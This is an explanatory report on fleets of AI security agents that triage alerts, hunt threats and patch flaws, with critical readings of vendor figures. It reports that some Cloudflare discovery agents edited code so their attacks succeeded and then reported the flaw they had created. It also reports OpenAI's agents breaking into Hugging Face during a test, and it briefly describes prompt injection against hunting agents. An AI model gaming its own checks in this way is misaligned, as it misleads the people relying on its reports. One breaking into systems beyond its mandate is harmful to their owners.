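# Semi-autonomous fleets of security agents: what they could do, and who oversees and answers for them

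## What is a semi-autonomous fleet of security agents?

A semi-autonomous fleet of security agents is a group of AI systems that together help defend an organisation's computers, accounts and data. Each agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools that let it search logs, read and edit code, or change account settings. The agents complete some kinds of action alone and hold others until a person approves them. They join a long-established kind of team, the security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

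### One alert in a conventional SOC

Suppose someone logs in to the account of a payroll clerk in Leeds at three in the morning, from a country where the company has no staff. A detection tool compares the login with the clerk's history and raises an alert, a notice of a possible attack.

The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), a central store that collects records from across the organisation and looks for connections between them. In the largest companies, it can take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds or thousands of detection rules over them, according to practitioners cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

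A first-line analyst takes the alert from the queue and triages it, judging whether it is real and how urgent it is. The analyst checks whether the clerk is travelling and whether the login passed the second identity check. If the clerk is on holiday, the analyst closes the alert with a disposition (verdict) of "expected behaviour". If nothing explains the login, the alert passes to a more senior analyst, who checks what the account did next. The main tool for this is EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each laptop and server that records which programs run and can cut the machine off from the network. If the analyst finds that someone has downloaded the payroll file, containment begins, and the analyst suspends the account, ends its open sessions and isolates the laptop. A third tier of specialists may then search for traces of the same intruder elsewhere.

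SOAR tools (security orchestration, automation and response) already do some of this without people. They run playbooks, which are scripted sequences of steps. A playbook for unusual logins might look up the foreign IP address, check the travel calendar, open a ticket and, if the address is on a list of known malicious addresses, suspend the account.

### From playbook to agent, and from agent to fleet

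The engineer who writes a playbook fixes every branch in advance. An agent gets the alert, a goal and a set of tools, and chooses each step based on the results of the last. If the travel calendar is empty, the playbook above has no more checks to run, so it passes the alert to a person. An agent might instead search for the clerk's other sessions, find the laptop active in Leeds at the same minute, and then look for activity from the same foreign address on other accounts, all without anyone having scripted that sequence. Agents are therefore less predictable than playbooks, and two runs on the same alert can take different routes.

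Fixed automation is still useful alongside agents. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* describes a design with both. When someone steals a password, fixed controls follow policy to lock the account and isolate the device within seconds, without reasoning about the case. Meanwhile, an agent gathers related activity from email, devices and cloud services, so the analyst starts with the evidence already collected. Microsoft also claims that its fixed controls disrupt attacks such as ransomware in three minutes on average. If Microsoft's own figure is roughly right, ordinary rules can provide much of the speed credited to agents when an attack is familiar, and agents are useful for the cases that no rule settles.

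A fleet is many such agents running at once under shared orchestration, permissions and records. Orchestration is the software that hands out the work and collects the results. It may give each alert to a fresh copy of one agent, or split an investigation among specialists, such as one for email and another for device logs. Twenty analysts who each consult a chatbot are not running a fleet, because the chatbots work separately. In a fleet, a change to a shared instruction reaches every agent at once, whether it is an improvement or a mistake.

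### Capability, authority and autonomy

"Semi-autonomous" describes how independently an agent is permitted to act, not how competent it is. Capability is what an agent is able to do, such as tracing a stolen session across four systems. Authority is what it may do, which depends on the systems its credentials open and the actions the organisation's policy allows there. Autonomy is how independently it may use that authority. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval, whereas with a human on the loop, the agents act while a person watches and can stop them or reverse their actions.

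An agent's capability, authority and autonomy vary separately. A highly capable agent may have read-only access and so be unable to harm anything directly. Another may have authority to suspend any account in the company but need an analyst's approval each time. A third may be allowed only to close duplicate alerts, but do so a thousand times a day without asking. A buyer therefore learns little from a single label for a whole product, even a numbered level of autonomy. A fleet is semi-autonomous when its agents must ask for approval before some actions but not others.

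In *The Defender's Window*, an essay from August 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman recommends widening an agent's permissions step by step. He advises teams to start the agent on alerts that analysts have already resolved, with read-only access and a human making every decision. The agent later moves on to triaging live alerts, and then to automatically closing narrowly defined false positives (harmless events mistaken for attacks). A team could use the same model at every stage.

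Most teams are still near the cautious end. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, paid for by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. It found that 44% let AI recommend actions that a human then carries out, and 13% limit it to read-only triage. Another 30% let it execute low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it execute medium-risk ones. Nobody allowed full unsupervised autonomy. These percentages may be based on only about 100 answers, since only 40% of the 250 were running AI in their SOC.

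### Why organisations want them

The usual reason is the volume of alerts, and the figures for it vary widely. There are at least three recent surveys besides Prophet's. The Ponemon Institute ran one for Crogl, another seller of AI for SOCs, and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives the results. Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security professionals, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. In mid-2025, the research firm Omdia surveyed 300 at organisations with more than 750 employees for Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026).

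| Survey | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl (TechSpective) | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI (Techzine) | 2,992, down from 3,832 a year earlier | 63% |
| Omdia for Microsoft | no figure | 42% |
| Prophet Security (Kohgadai) | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | mean 28%, median 22% |

Every sponsor of these surveys sells a product marketed as a way to reduce the alert backlog. The respondents also cannot all mean the same thing by "investigate". In the Ponemon survey, seven people handle the 4,330 daily alerts and investigate 37% of them. That is about 230 alerts per person per day, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Kohgadai puts a thorough investigation at 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. The surveys show only roughly how many alerts go unexamined, somewhere between a fifth and two thirds.

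But even the lowest of these volumes is hard to staff. A hundred alerts a day at 45 minutes each take 75 hours, or more than nine full shifts, and 35% of the SOCs in the Prophet survey have fewer than ten full-time analysts.

Most of the neglected alerts are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, had any link to a true attack. At that rate, a filter that caught every attack and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless alerts would pass on about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so 99% of what reached the analyst would still be noise. This is the base-rate problem, and it is why analysts stop trusting alerts. Yet some neglected alerts matter. Of Kohgadai's respondents, 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data at risk or threatened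 to disrupt the business. And 40% had switched off a detection rule, or thought they might, because they lacked the people to follow up its alerts.

At the largest scale, no human team could do the first round of filtering. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a service that watches many customers at once and produces 14 million leads a day. From these it sends about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

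Speed is the other reason. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the interval between an attacker's first access and the move to a second system. In the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. An intruder with the payroll clerk's password may not need a second system. The company's threat-hunting report describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. In Kohgadai's survey, analysts take an average of 55 minutes to pick up an alert (the median is 23), and then they still have to investigate it.

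Vendors like this comparison, but it is not quite fair. The waiting times cover every alert, including trivial ones, and an analyst can suspend an account long before finishing the investigation. Still, five minutes is less than the median wait.

Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports a finding from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, but these are the alerts that overloaded teams leave unread.

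But the same investigations found that the median time intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days in espionage cases. When a spy can stay hidden for months, saving minutes on each alert matters less than noticing the right one. Kutscher also declines to call 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures. SOCs would therefore be under pressure even if no attacker had ever used a language model.

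So far, security teams have found it easier to buy AI than to reorganise around it. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which polled 444 practitioners, found that 79% of SOCs had AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### The "defender's window"

Brockman's essay argues more urgently that defenders have a head start and will soon lose it. He wrote it after OpenAI's own agents, during a test in July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that AI increasingly automates parts of real attacks, which makes long-standing weaknesses, such as a forgotten permission or a bug deep in old code, easy to find and exploit. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair those weaknesses. OpenAI gave its strongest cyber capabilities to vetted defenders first. Since then, other companies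 have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He places these only a few months behind, which is how long he expects the defenders' head start to last.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, from April 2026, already discussed turning a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* identifies another asset for defenders, who can give agents direct access to their own code. In August, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's *An open letter for a global surge in cyber defense*.

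Sources disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, argues that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI threatens to make it overwhelming. The three also expect AI to help defenders, perhaps eventually producing networks that repair themselves, but they call all of this speculation. In Alspach (2026), *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months*, Galina Antova, who runs the security start-up Kai, says attackers are ahead now but defenders may gain a permanent advantage in 12 to 18 months, nearly the reverse of Brockman's timetable. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* sees at least a temporary advantage for defenders. It cites Google's threat-intelligence team, which found that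 disclosures of new flaws roughly doubled over the first half of 2026, while attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of them. That low rate is mildly reassuring, although one working flaw is enough for an attack.

Defenders struggle more with fixing flaws than with finding them. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) points to airport machines that still run Windows XP because other software depends on something equally old. Attackers don't have to wait for a change board or next year's budget. Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, three prominent security executives, told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them. According to Bloomberg Opinion, many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. For flaws with a publicly available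 working demonstration of the attack, CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

Others worry that agents are being deployed too quickly. SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*, a commentary that draws on research by the security vendor SimSpace, warns that untested agents with access to production code may create new vulnerabilities. The danger is real, but Brockman is more careful than his critics acknowledge. He tells teams not to start by building an autonomous SOC, and to keep human review for consequential changes.

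He is also selling something, since the essay recommends OpenAI's coding agent and its vetted-access programme, though it acknowledges that competitors exist. Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that even the company's post about the break-in ended with a pitch for its products, and OpenAI's *Intelligence at Work* advertised a customer keynote under the essay's title. In Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions*, Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock objects that companies asking governments to fund defensive AI would be paid to supply it, but adds that this does not make the warning wrong. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs observes that some of the signatories are shortening the window by building stronger models.

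This is a good reason to want an independent measurement of the lag between the best models and the open ones, which Brockman doesn't offer, but it doesn't refute the argument. The argument also applies better to repairing flaws than to sorting alerts, because a flaw that a company repairs during the window stays repaired when attackers catch up, while new alerts arrive every day and a head start in sorting them has no lasting benefit.

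## How do agents triage, investigate and respond to alerts?

An agent works through an alert in much the same order as an analyst, from gathering context to recording a verdict. The system then closes the case, passes it to a person or starts containing the threat.

### From alert to disposition

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence"), a system of this kind that its security team runs. One part, CLUE Triage, reviews every incoming alert before an analyst sees it. The other, CLUE Investigate, takes questions in plain English, such as which logins to one system failed over the past day, and searches the security logs for the answers.

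If CLUE received the alert about the payroll clerk in Leeds, CLUE Triage would search Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and the company's data warehouse for an explanation. A message about a work trip could explain the login, and past records could show whether the clerk ever works at three in the morning. Code helps more with alerts about software. For example, if a program is flagged for possible theft because it copies thousands of files, the agent might read the code and find that it runs a scheduled backup.

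Jackie Bow, the team's technical lead, thinks this internal context is what alerts usually lack. But an intruder can tamper with some of it. For example, someone who controls the clerk's account can post a message about a trip, so an agent should trust that message less than a booking in the travel office's records.

CLUE Triage then records one of four dispositions (false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour) and a confidence score, which analysts use to decide where to look first. A score of 90% is only useful if about 90% of the verdicts with that score are correct, and Anthropic does not report checking this.

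For a fuller investigation, CLUE Investigate uses several agents. An orchestrator breaks the question into parts and sends sub-agents to query databases in parallel. In the clerk's case, one sub-agent might list the account's logins over the past month while another checks which files the account has opened since three o'clock and a third looks for the same foreign address on other accounts. The orchestrator combines the findings, sends more queries if new questions come up, and writes a summary. The wait for each round of queries therefore depends on the slowest one.

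An average session involves 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries. A tool call is any use of an outside system, such as opening a document or searching a log. Anthropic says the whole process takes three to four minutes, compared with hours by hand. In a demonstration, the team asked CLUE whether three contractors had opened any documents in the past two months that they shouldn't have. CLUE finished in minutes, while Bow estimated that a person would need at least half a day.

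The team considered scripting every step, as SOAR playbooks do, but decided to specify only which tools and data the agents may use. The agents sometimes investigated in ways the engineers would not have prescribed, and some of these turned up context the team would otherwise have missed. This variation makes it harder to use an investigation as evidence, although CLUE keeps a transcript of each one.

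### What CLUE's figures measure

Anthropic reports that CLUE Triage has cut the share of alerts that are false positives from roughly one in three to 7%. The figure seems to describe the alerts that reach analysts. If it does, analysts waste much less time on them.

But the 7% does not show how many attacks CLUE misses. If 400 of 600 alerts were genuine, an agent that escalated all 400 along with 30 false ones would have a false-positive share of 7%. An agent that escalated only 200 genuine alerts and 15 false ones would have the same share, despite wrongly closing the other 200 genuine alerts.

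The starting false-positive rate of one in three is also surprisingly low, given that only one alert in 10,000 at the large SOC had any link to a real attack. The two figures probably count different things. A detection rule can correctly spot an unusual login that turns out to be harmless, and some teams call that a true positive because the rule worked. CLUE has separate labels for "true positive" and "malicious", which suggests that Anthropic counts this way, but it doesn't define them. Other companies can't assume that their false-positive rate would fall from a third to 7%.

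The estimate of time saved also calls for caution. Over 30 days, CLUE ran about 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls, which Anthropic estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours, or 234 working days. Dividing the query and tool-call totals by their averages per session gives about 1,080 investigations, or 36 a day, so the estimate implies about 105 minutes of human work for each. That is longer than the 75 minutes that respondents to Prophet Security's survey gave for a thorough manual investigation.

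Anthropic also says that CLUE makes far more tool calls than an analyst reasonably could. Without CLUE, analysts would therefore have left much of this work undone, so the 1,870 hours are better understood as the time it would take to do the work by hand than as time analysts saved. To measure the saving, Anthropic would have to compare the hours its analysts spent on alerts before and after adopting CLUE, including the time they now spend checking its verdicts.

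The extra work may still be valuable. Before CLUE, the team had no time for low-confidence signals, and now it processes thousands of them in batches. Since nobody used to read these signals, an agent that misses some of the attacks in them is still an improvement, unlike one that closes an alert an analyst would have caught. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say how often Claude catches what analysts would miss, or the reverse, and is still building the means to find out. Its team reviews CLUE's dispositions and tracks disagreements, but this reveals a missed attack only when a person has looked at the same alert.

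### Closing, escalating and containing

Anthropic does not describe CLUE taking any containment action. Google has published more about how a verdict leads to an action, in its documentation for the Triage and Investigation agent it sells as part of its security platform. Like CLUE, this agent consists of several sub-agents.

According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent waits five minutes by default after an alert so that its search can include late-arriving records. It then makes a quick assessment and stops if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise it runs several checks in parallel. It compares addresses and files with Google's threat intelligence, looks up when the organisation first and last saw them, searches for related network traffic and reconstructs which program started which. If the results leave gaps, the agent plans and runs further searches.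 It ends with a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps.

An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. With the default delay, the verdict arrives about six minutes after the alert on average, but CrowdStrike described a group that took over an account and stole data in under five minutes. The agent also doesn't keep a queue, so once alerts exceed the service's limit, it does not analyse the rest automatically. Customers need another way to handle those alerts during a surge, when an attack may be under way.

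The customer decides what follows the verdict. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how to put the agent inside an ordinary playbook, which then branches according to the result:

| Agent's verdict | Next step in Google's example |
|---|---|
| True positive | Containment, such as isolating the computer or blocking the user |
| False positive, high confidence | Close the alert |
| False positive, low or medium confidence | Send to an analyst |

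The agent judges the alert and fixed software carries out the action, so the agent can't invent a new form of containment halfway through a case. But the software can still act on a wrong verdict. The example requires high confidence before closing an alert but not before isolating a computer, so a customer who copied it exactly could disconnect a working server on a weak suspicion. The customer must also choose whether the playbook stops or continues when the agent can't produce a result.

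Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes a human who stays in the loop for final decisions. In the example above, however, the playbook closes high-confidence false positives without a human seeing them first. People are on the loop for those alerts only if someone reviews the closed cases.

Wrongly closing an alert is the riskier error in one respect, because it usually ends the investigation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common agent designs on recorded attacks. When the searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the alerts from real attacks. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong log or hour. A safer pipeline would require positive evidence of a harmless cause, such as a confirmed trip, before closing the clerk's alert.

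### What companies use and what they have announced

Companies often describe current products and future plans in the same paragraph. This table separates the two, based on posts and documentation from May to August 2026.

| Company | In regular use | In preview, partly in place or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First-pass triage of every alert; parallel log searches | Hunting without an alert |
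| OpenAI | AI triage of almost all initial alerts | Wider use of limited automated responses |
| Microsoft | Triage of emails that employees report as suspicious | Triage of selected cloud and identity alerts; an agent that looks for missed attacks |
| Google | Triage and Investigation agent | Agent-driven containment; agents that write detection rules and hunt for threats |

OpenAI gives the least detail. Brockman writes that AI triages almost all of the company's initial security alerts before people become involved. OpenAI is also "increasingly" connecting its detections to "bounded automated responses", he writes, while people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions. He doesn't list these responses, which could range from ending a login session to isolating a server. He also doesn't give the number of alerts or an error rate, or say whether the triage system flagged OpenAI's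 own agents when they broke into its research infrastructure in July.

OpenAI (2026), for example, describes how it triages alerts about Codex, its coding agent, as of May. When security software reports unusual activity by Codex on an employee's computer, a triage agent reads Codex's own logs. These show what the employee asked for, which tools Codex used, which actions somebody approved and which network connections the system blocked. If Codex opened a file of passwords, ordinary security logs would record only that a program had read the file, but the Codex logs could show whether the employee's request required it. The triage agent then passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected behaviour, an innocent mistake or something to escalate.

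Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs when a supported alert arrives. It assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can follow its work. It marks alerts it judges to be false alarms as false positives and resolves them, but if it finds an attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Its required permissions let it read security data and manage alerts, but not suspend accounts or isolate machines. A wrong verdict can therefore hide an attack, but it can't directly shut down a system such as payroll.

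The agent began as a phishing tool, and Microsoft has tested it in controlled evaluations. Triage of emails that employees report is generally available, while triage of several dozen kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert is in preview. One of the identity alerts is for an account takeover after password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. None of the three covers the payroll clerk's unusual login. For email alerts, an analyst can correct a verdict and explain why, and the agent can store the explanation as a lesson for similar cases, but only if the analyst explicitly chooses to teach it.

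Microsoft also reports two versions of a figure from its own SOC. In *The agentic SOC*, it says that agents automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in live environments, under the supervision of its experts. In a white paper, it says that agents autonomously investigate 75% of incoming incidents, a much broader claim because phishing and malware are only two kinds of incident. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, but Microsoft publishes neither the number of cases nor the share of correct verdicts for either version.

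Google's Triage and Investigation agent is generally available. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that it has investigated more than 5 million alerts and reduced a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported the same total in April, as the count for the past year. That is about 13,700 alerts a day across all of Google's customers, or about three times the daily load of one average organisation in the Ponemon survey and more than 130 times Prophet's median. The total shows that customers use the agent but doesn't measure the accuracy of its verdicts. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google published no false-positive rates, no range of results across customers and no detailed criteria for when containment needs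 a person's approval.

In June, Google offered automated investigation as a finished product, but its agents for containment, hunting and writing detection rules were still in preview. TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans* describes Google's direction as a move from human-led to human-overseen defence, and Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, expects this to lead eventually to an autonomous SOC.

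### Hunting without an alert

These triage agents all start work when an alert arrives, but an intruder who logs in from Leeds with the clerk's password during office hours and opens a few extra payroll files each day may never trigger one. Threat hunting is the search for such intruders. A human hunter starts from a hypothesis, for example that someone is slowly collecting files through a payroll account, and looks for evidence in the logs.

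Anthropic wants CLUE's agents to hunt for threats continuously, looking for anomalies that match no existing rule and for actions that seem normal individually but odd in combination. Google's Threat Hunting agent searches historical logs for similar hidden activity. Neither company has published results for hunting.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes and reports results for Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which looks for parts of an attack that existing alerts missed. Every few minutes, the system picks high-priority incidents and gathers records about the users, devices and addresses involved. It follows promising leads for two rounds and condenses the results into a timeline. A planner then proposes explanations, including harmless ones, and an executor searches the timeline for evidence for and against each.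 The executor ignores the original alerts so that it doesn't treat a machine as compromised merely because a rule flagged it. If the agent finds malicious activity that no alert covers, it writes a new alert for the analysts.

Over 120 days, the agent raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% to be correct, which is a good rate for attacks that the existing rules had missed. However, the grades came from only 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations to which Microsoft has deployed the agent, and customers may not grade a representative selection. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* (2026) reports that virtually no rival has published comparable figures, and that Microsoft planned to include the agent in a standard business subscription, Microsoft 365 E5, from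 July. Microsoft still labelled the agent a preview in its June documentation.

Customer grades don't measure what the agent misses, so Freitas and Gharib tested that separately. They took ten complex incidents, removed every alert from one phase of each attack, and checked whether the agent could recover that phase from the raw records. Using GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one behind the customer figures, the agent recovered about two-thirds of the hidden activity, and 97% of what it reported was correct. The sample was small, and the test was easier than true hunting because an average of ten other alerts still pointed to the same attack.

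Without an alert, an agent needs another way to decide where to look. The Microsoft agent's median investigation takes 28 minutes and costs $2.04 in model use, which is cheap for a serious incident. But a company that investigated each of 10,000 accounts once a day at that price would spend about $20,400 a day, or $7.4 million a year, not counting computing and storage. It could use a cheaper filter to choose which accounts to investigate, though such a filter would be similar to a detection rule.

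The base-rate problem would also be worse than for high-priority incidents, which have already passed through several filters. Even an agent that wrongly flagged only one account in a thousand would produce ten false alarms a day at the same company, each needing investigation. The agent would therefore need a good record of what is normal for each person and machine, and strong evidence before it raised an alert.

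A hunting agent would also need the right logs. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that their agent can't find an attack that leaves no observable records. According to TechInformed's account of Mandiant's investigations, attackers use network equipment that often lacks standard EDR monitoring, and a hunting agent couldn't see them there. The logs also need to go back far enough. The median espionage intrusion goes unnoticed for 122 days, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days has often lost the record of how the intruder got in.

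Hunting agents must also read a lot of text that attackers can influence, including file names, email subjects and login details. An attacker can hide instructions to the agent in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Microsoft's agent accepts only structured inputs, checks its outputs against a fixed format and filters for injected instructions. Freitas and Gharib nevertheless list attackers who shape their traces to mislead the model as a problem for future work.

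A successful hunt can make later ones unnecessary if the team turns its findings into an ordinary detection rule. Google's Detection Engineering agent is meant for this job. It reads reports of new attacks, simulates their traces and checks whether the customer's rules would fire. Ramsey and Chakravarty describe a trial on a supply-chain attack through Axios, a popular JavaScript library. Google's existing rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the way in and the final connection back to the attacker, so the team wrote new rules for both.

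## How do agents find and fix weaknesses before an attack?

A detection rule is useful only once an attack has begun. Agents can also search an organisation's own software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and repair them before an attack. Repairs carry a different risk from triage because they change working software, and a bad repair can break a service that was not under attack.

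In September 2026, OpenAI described the Defense Factory, a system it is building to find and fix weaknesses before an attack. Its agents repeat five stages: inventory, discovery, dynamic validation, ownership assignment and verified remediation.

### One flaw through the Defense Factory

Suppose the payroll clerk's employer has a website where staff download their payslips. Each payslip's number appears in the web address. The site checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the payslip is theirs, so any employee can read a colleague's payslip by changing the number.

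Agents need to know the site exists before they can find the flaw. During inventory, they compare cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data, link each exposed service to its code and the team responsible, and record any gaps. If an old copy of the payslip site is still running on a server that appears in none of these records, the agents will miss it at every later stage.

In discovery, agents read the site's code alongside a threat model, which describes who might attack the site and how. One agent notices the missing check. Its finding joins a pool of unconfirmed candidates, including existing vulnerability reports, some of which may describe the same flaw in different words.

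Dynamic validation means attempting the attack on an isolated copy of the system. An agent starts a copy of the payslip site with two invented employees, logs in as one and requests the other's payslip. If the payslip arrives, the agent saves the request and the response as evidence. If the site refuses, the suspected flaw may be a false positive, perhaps because another program checks ownership first. But if the copy has no working database, the request will fail whether or not the flaw is real, so the result is inconclusive. Afterwards the testing system discards the copy so that nothing left over can distort the next test.

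OpenAI requires more than reading the code to validate a flaw. An agent also needs approval, presumably from a person, before it adds the flaw to the issue tracker, the list engineers work from.

An agent then looks for the team that should make the repair. Suppose the human resources team took over the payslip site in the spring, but some records still name the payroll team. When the evidence conflicts, a person decides who owns the site. The right team now has a ticket but may not have read it yet.

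The agent writes a patch, a code change that makes the site compare the payslip's owner with the visitor. It repeats the attack on a patched copy and checks that the site still works normally. A careless patch might stop the attack but also lock out payroll clerks, who need to open other people's payslips. An engineer reviews the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code, and an authorized person approves its deployment to the live site. OpenAI has people independently verify deployed fixes and also proposes an automated retest. The ticket stays open if the retest fails or is inconclusive.

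The agents store what they learn in shared files named SECURITY.md, so the next scan could start with the information that payroll clerks are allowed to open other people's payslips. Any wrong entries would also carry over to that scan.

### How much OpenAI's figures show

The Defense Factory grew out of a largely human effort. OpenAI pulled more than 250 people into a security sprint that covered more than 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, while the inventory was still incomplete. That result depended on people putting other work aside, so it is little evidence of what agents can do in an ordinary week. OpenAI also doesn't say how many urgent issues remained open.

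Its other results are all percentages:

| Measure | Result | What OpenAI did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Findings identified as duplicates | 37% | Number of findings |
| Findings reproduced at runtime | 19.5% | Number tested, and whether duplicates were still among them |
| False positives after dynamic validation | 0.81% | Number validated, and who judged them false |
| Ownership assignments accepted | 90.6% | Number of assignments |
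| Fixes rolled back | 0.53% | Number of fixes, and how long OpenAI watched them |

Without the denominators, a reader can only work out the minimum sample sizes, which are 187 fixes for the 0.53% rate and 123 findings for the 0.81% rate. A rate of 0.53% could mean one rollback among 187 fixes or 53 among 10,000. The smaller sample would be weak evidence, because one more rollback would double the rate.

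The false-positive rate is the most impressive of these figures. Suppose 1,000 findings enter validation and agents reproduce 195 of them. If 0.81% of the reproduced findings are false, engineers waste time on only one or two. Some of the other 805 describe flaws that don't exist, but agents couldn't reproduce others because the copy lacked a component or differed from the live system. OpenAI worked on telling these cases apart but doesn't report how many there were of each. If one in ten of the 805 were real, the company would have about 80 unconfirmed flaws, besides any missed during discovery.

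The rollback rate can also be misread, because engineers usually roll back a patch when it breaks something they can see. A patch that breaks nothing but only partly fixes the flaw can stay in place unnoticed. Such patches may be common. EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026) reports on research in which the password company 1Password had two leading models write 6,080 patches for six known flaws in open-source software. More than half did not fully fix the flaw. The research covered only six flaws, with about 1,000 attempts at each, so the rate could be quite different for others.

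OpenAI's retests should catch many bad patches, but a retest covers only the attack that someone thought to repeat. If the payslip patch fixed the website but left the same flaw in the phone app, repeating the original attack on the website would not reveal it.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other companies to measure whether deployed fixes close exposures faster and whether the work can expand without a matching increase in human effort. These are the right measures because the argument for the defender's window depends on speed, but OpenAI publishes neither for its own system.

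### Cloudflare's count

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, has been more open with its numbers. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that scanned 128 code repositories after about six weeks of development. (A repository is the store that holds one project's code.) The lifetime totals in June were as follows:

| Step | Findings |
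|---|---|
| Candidates from the discovery agents | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding another scanner's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

Duplicates made up 39% of the combined pool, close to OpenAI's 37%. Agents that repeatedly search the same code will find the same flaw many times, so a company that counted raw findings would greatly overstate what it had discovered.

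Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and a different one to judge them, because agents can be unreliable judges of their own work. Some agents edited the source code so that their attack would succeed, then reported the flaw they had created. Others reported it as a flaw that someone with permission to write to a database could do so. Each discovery agent must now state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses, and supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unedited code.

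Even so, Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate, because nobody has a list of every real flaw to compare against. A single run of its early tool found only about half of what several runs found together, and repeat scans with the current system still turn up new flaws. The system also automatically reruns any hunt that finishes with no findings, because the hunt may have crashed.

People still do much of the work. When an agent lacks something it needs for a test, such as a particular operating system, it adds a request to a list. Agents have made 25,472 of these requests, or about 200 per repository. The system can handle some itself, but a person has to supply much of the rest. Another agent adapts the proposed patch and runs a test that must fail before the change and pass after it. The agent never merges the patch, and a person must review it first.

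Cloudflare does not report how many of the 7,245 findings its teams have fixed. It describes the project as an isolated experiment and says the findings are not unpatched flaws in its live systems, but it also says its teams are still applying fixes.

### What Ramp's people did

Engineers at Ramp, a financial-technology company, made a bolder claim in a post titled "We proactively fixed ~100 security issues in 6 days with 0 humans".

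tl;dr sec's *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals* summarises the method. A coordinator starts a group of detector agents, each specialising in one kind of flaw. One might look only for missing ownership checks like the one on the payslip site. A manager agent then challenges their findings, which cut false positives by about 40% in a sample. For each surviving flaw, a validator agent writes a test that passes only if the software is secure, and a fixer agent changes the code until it does.

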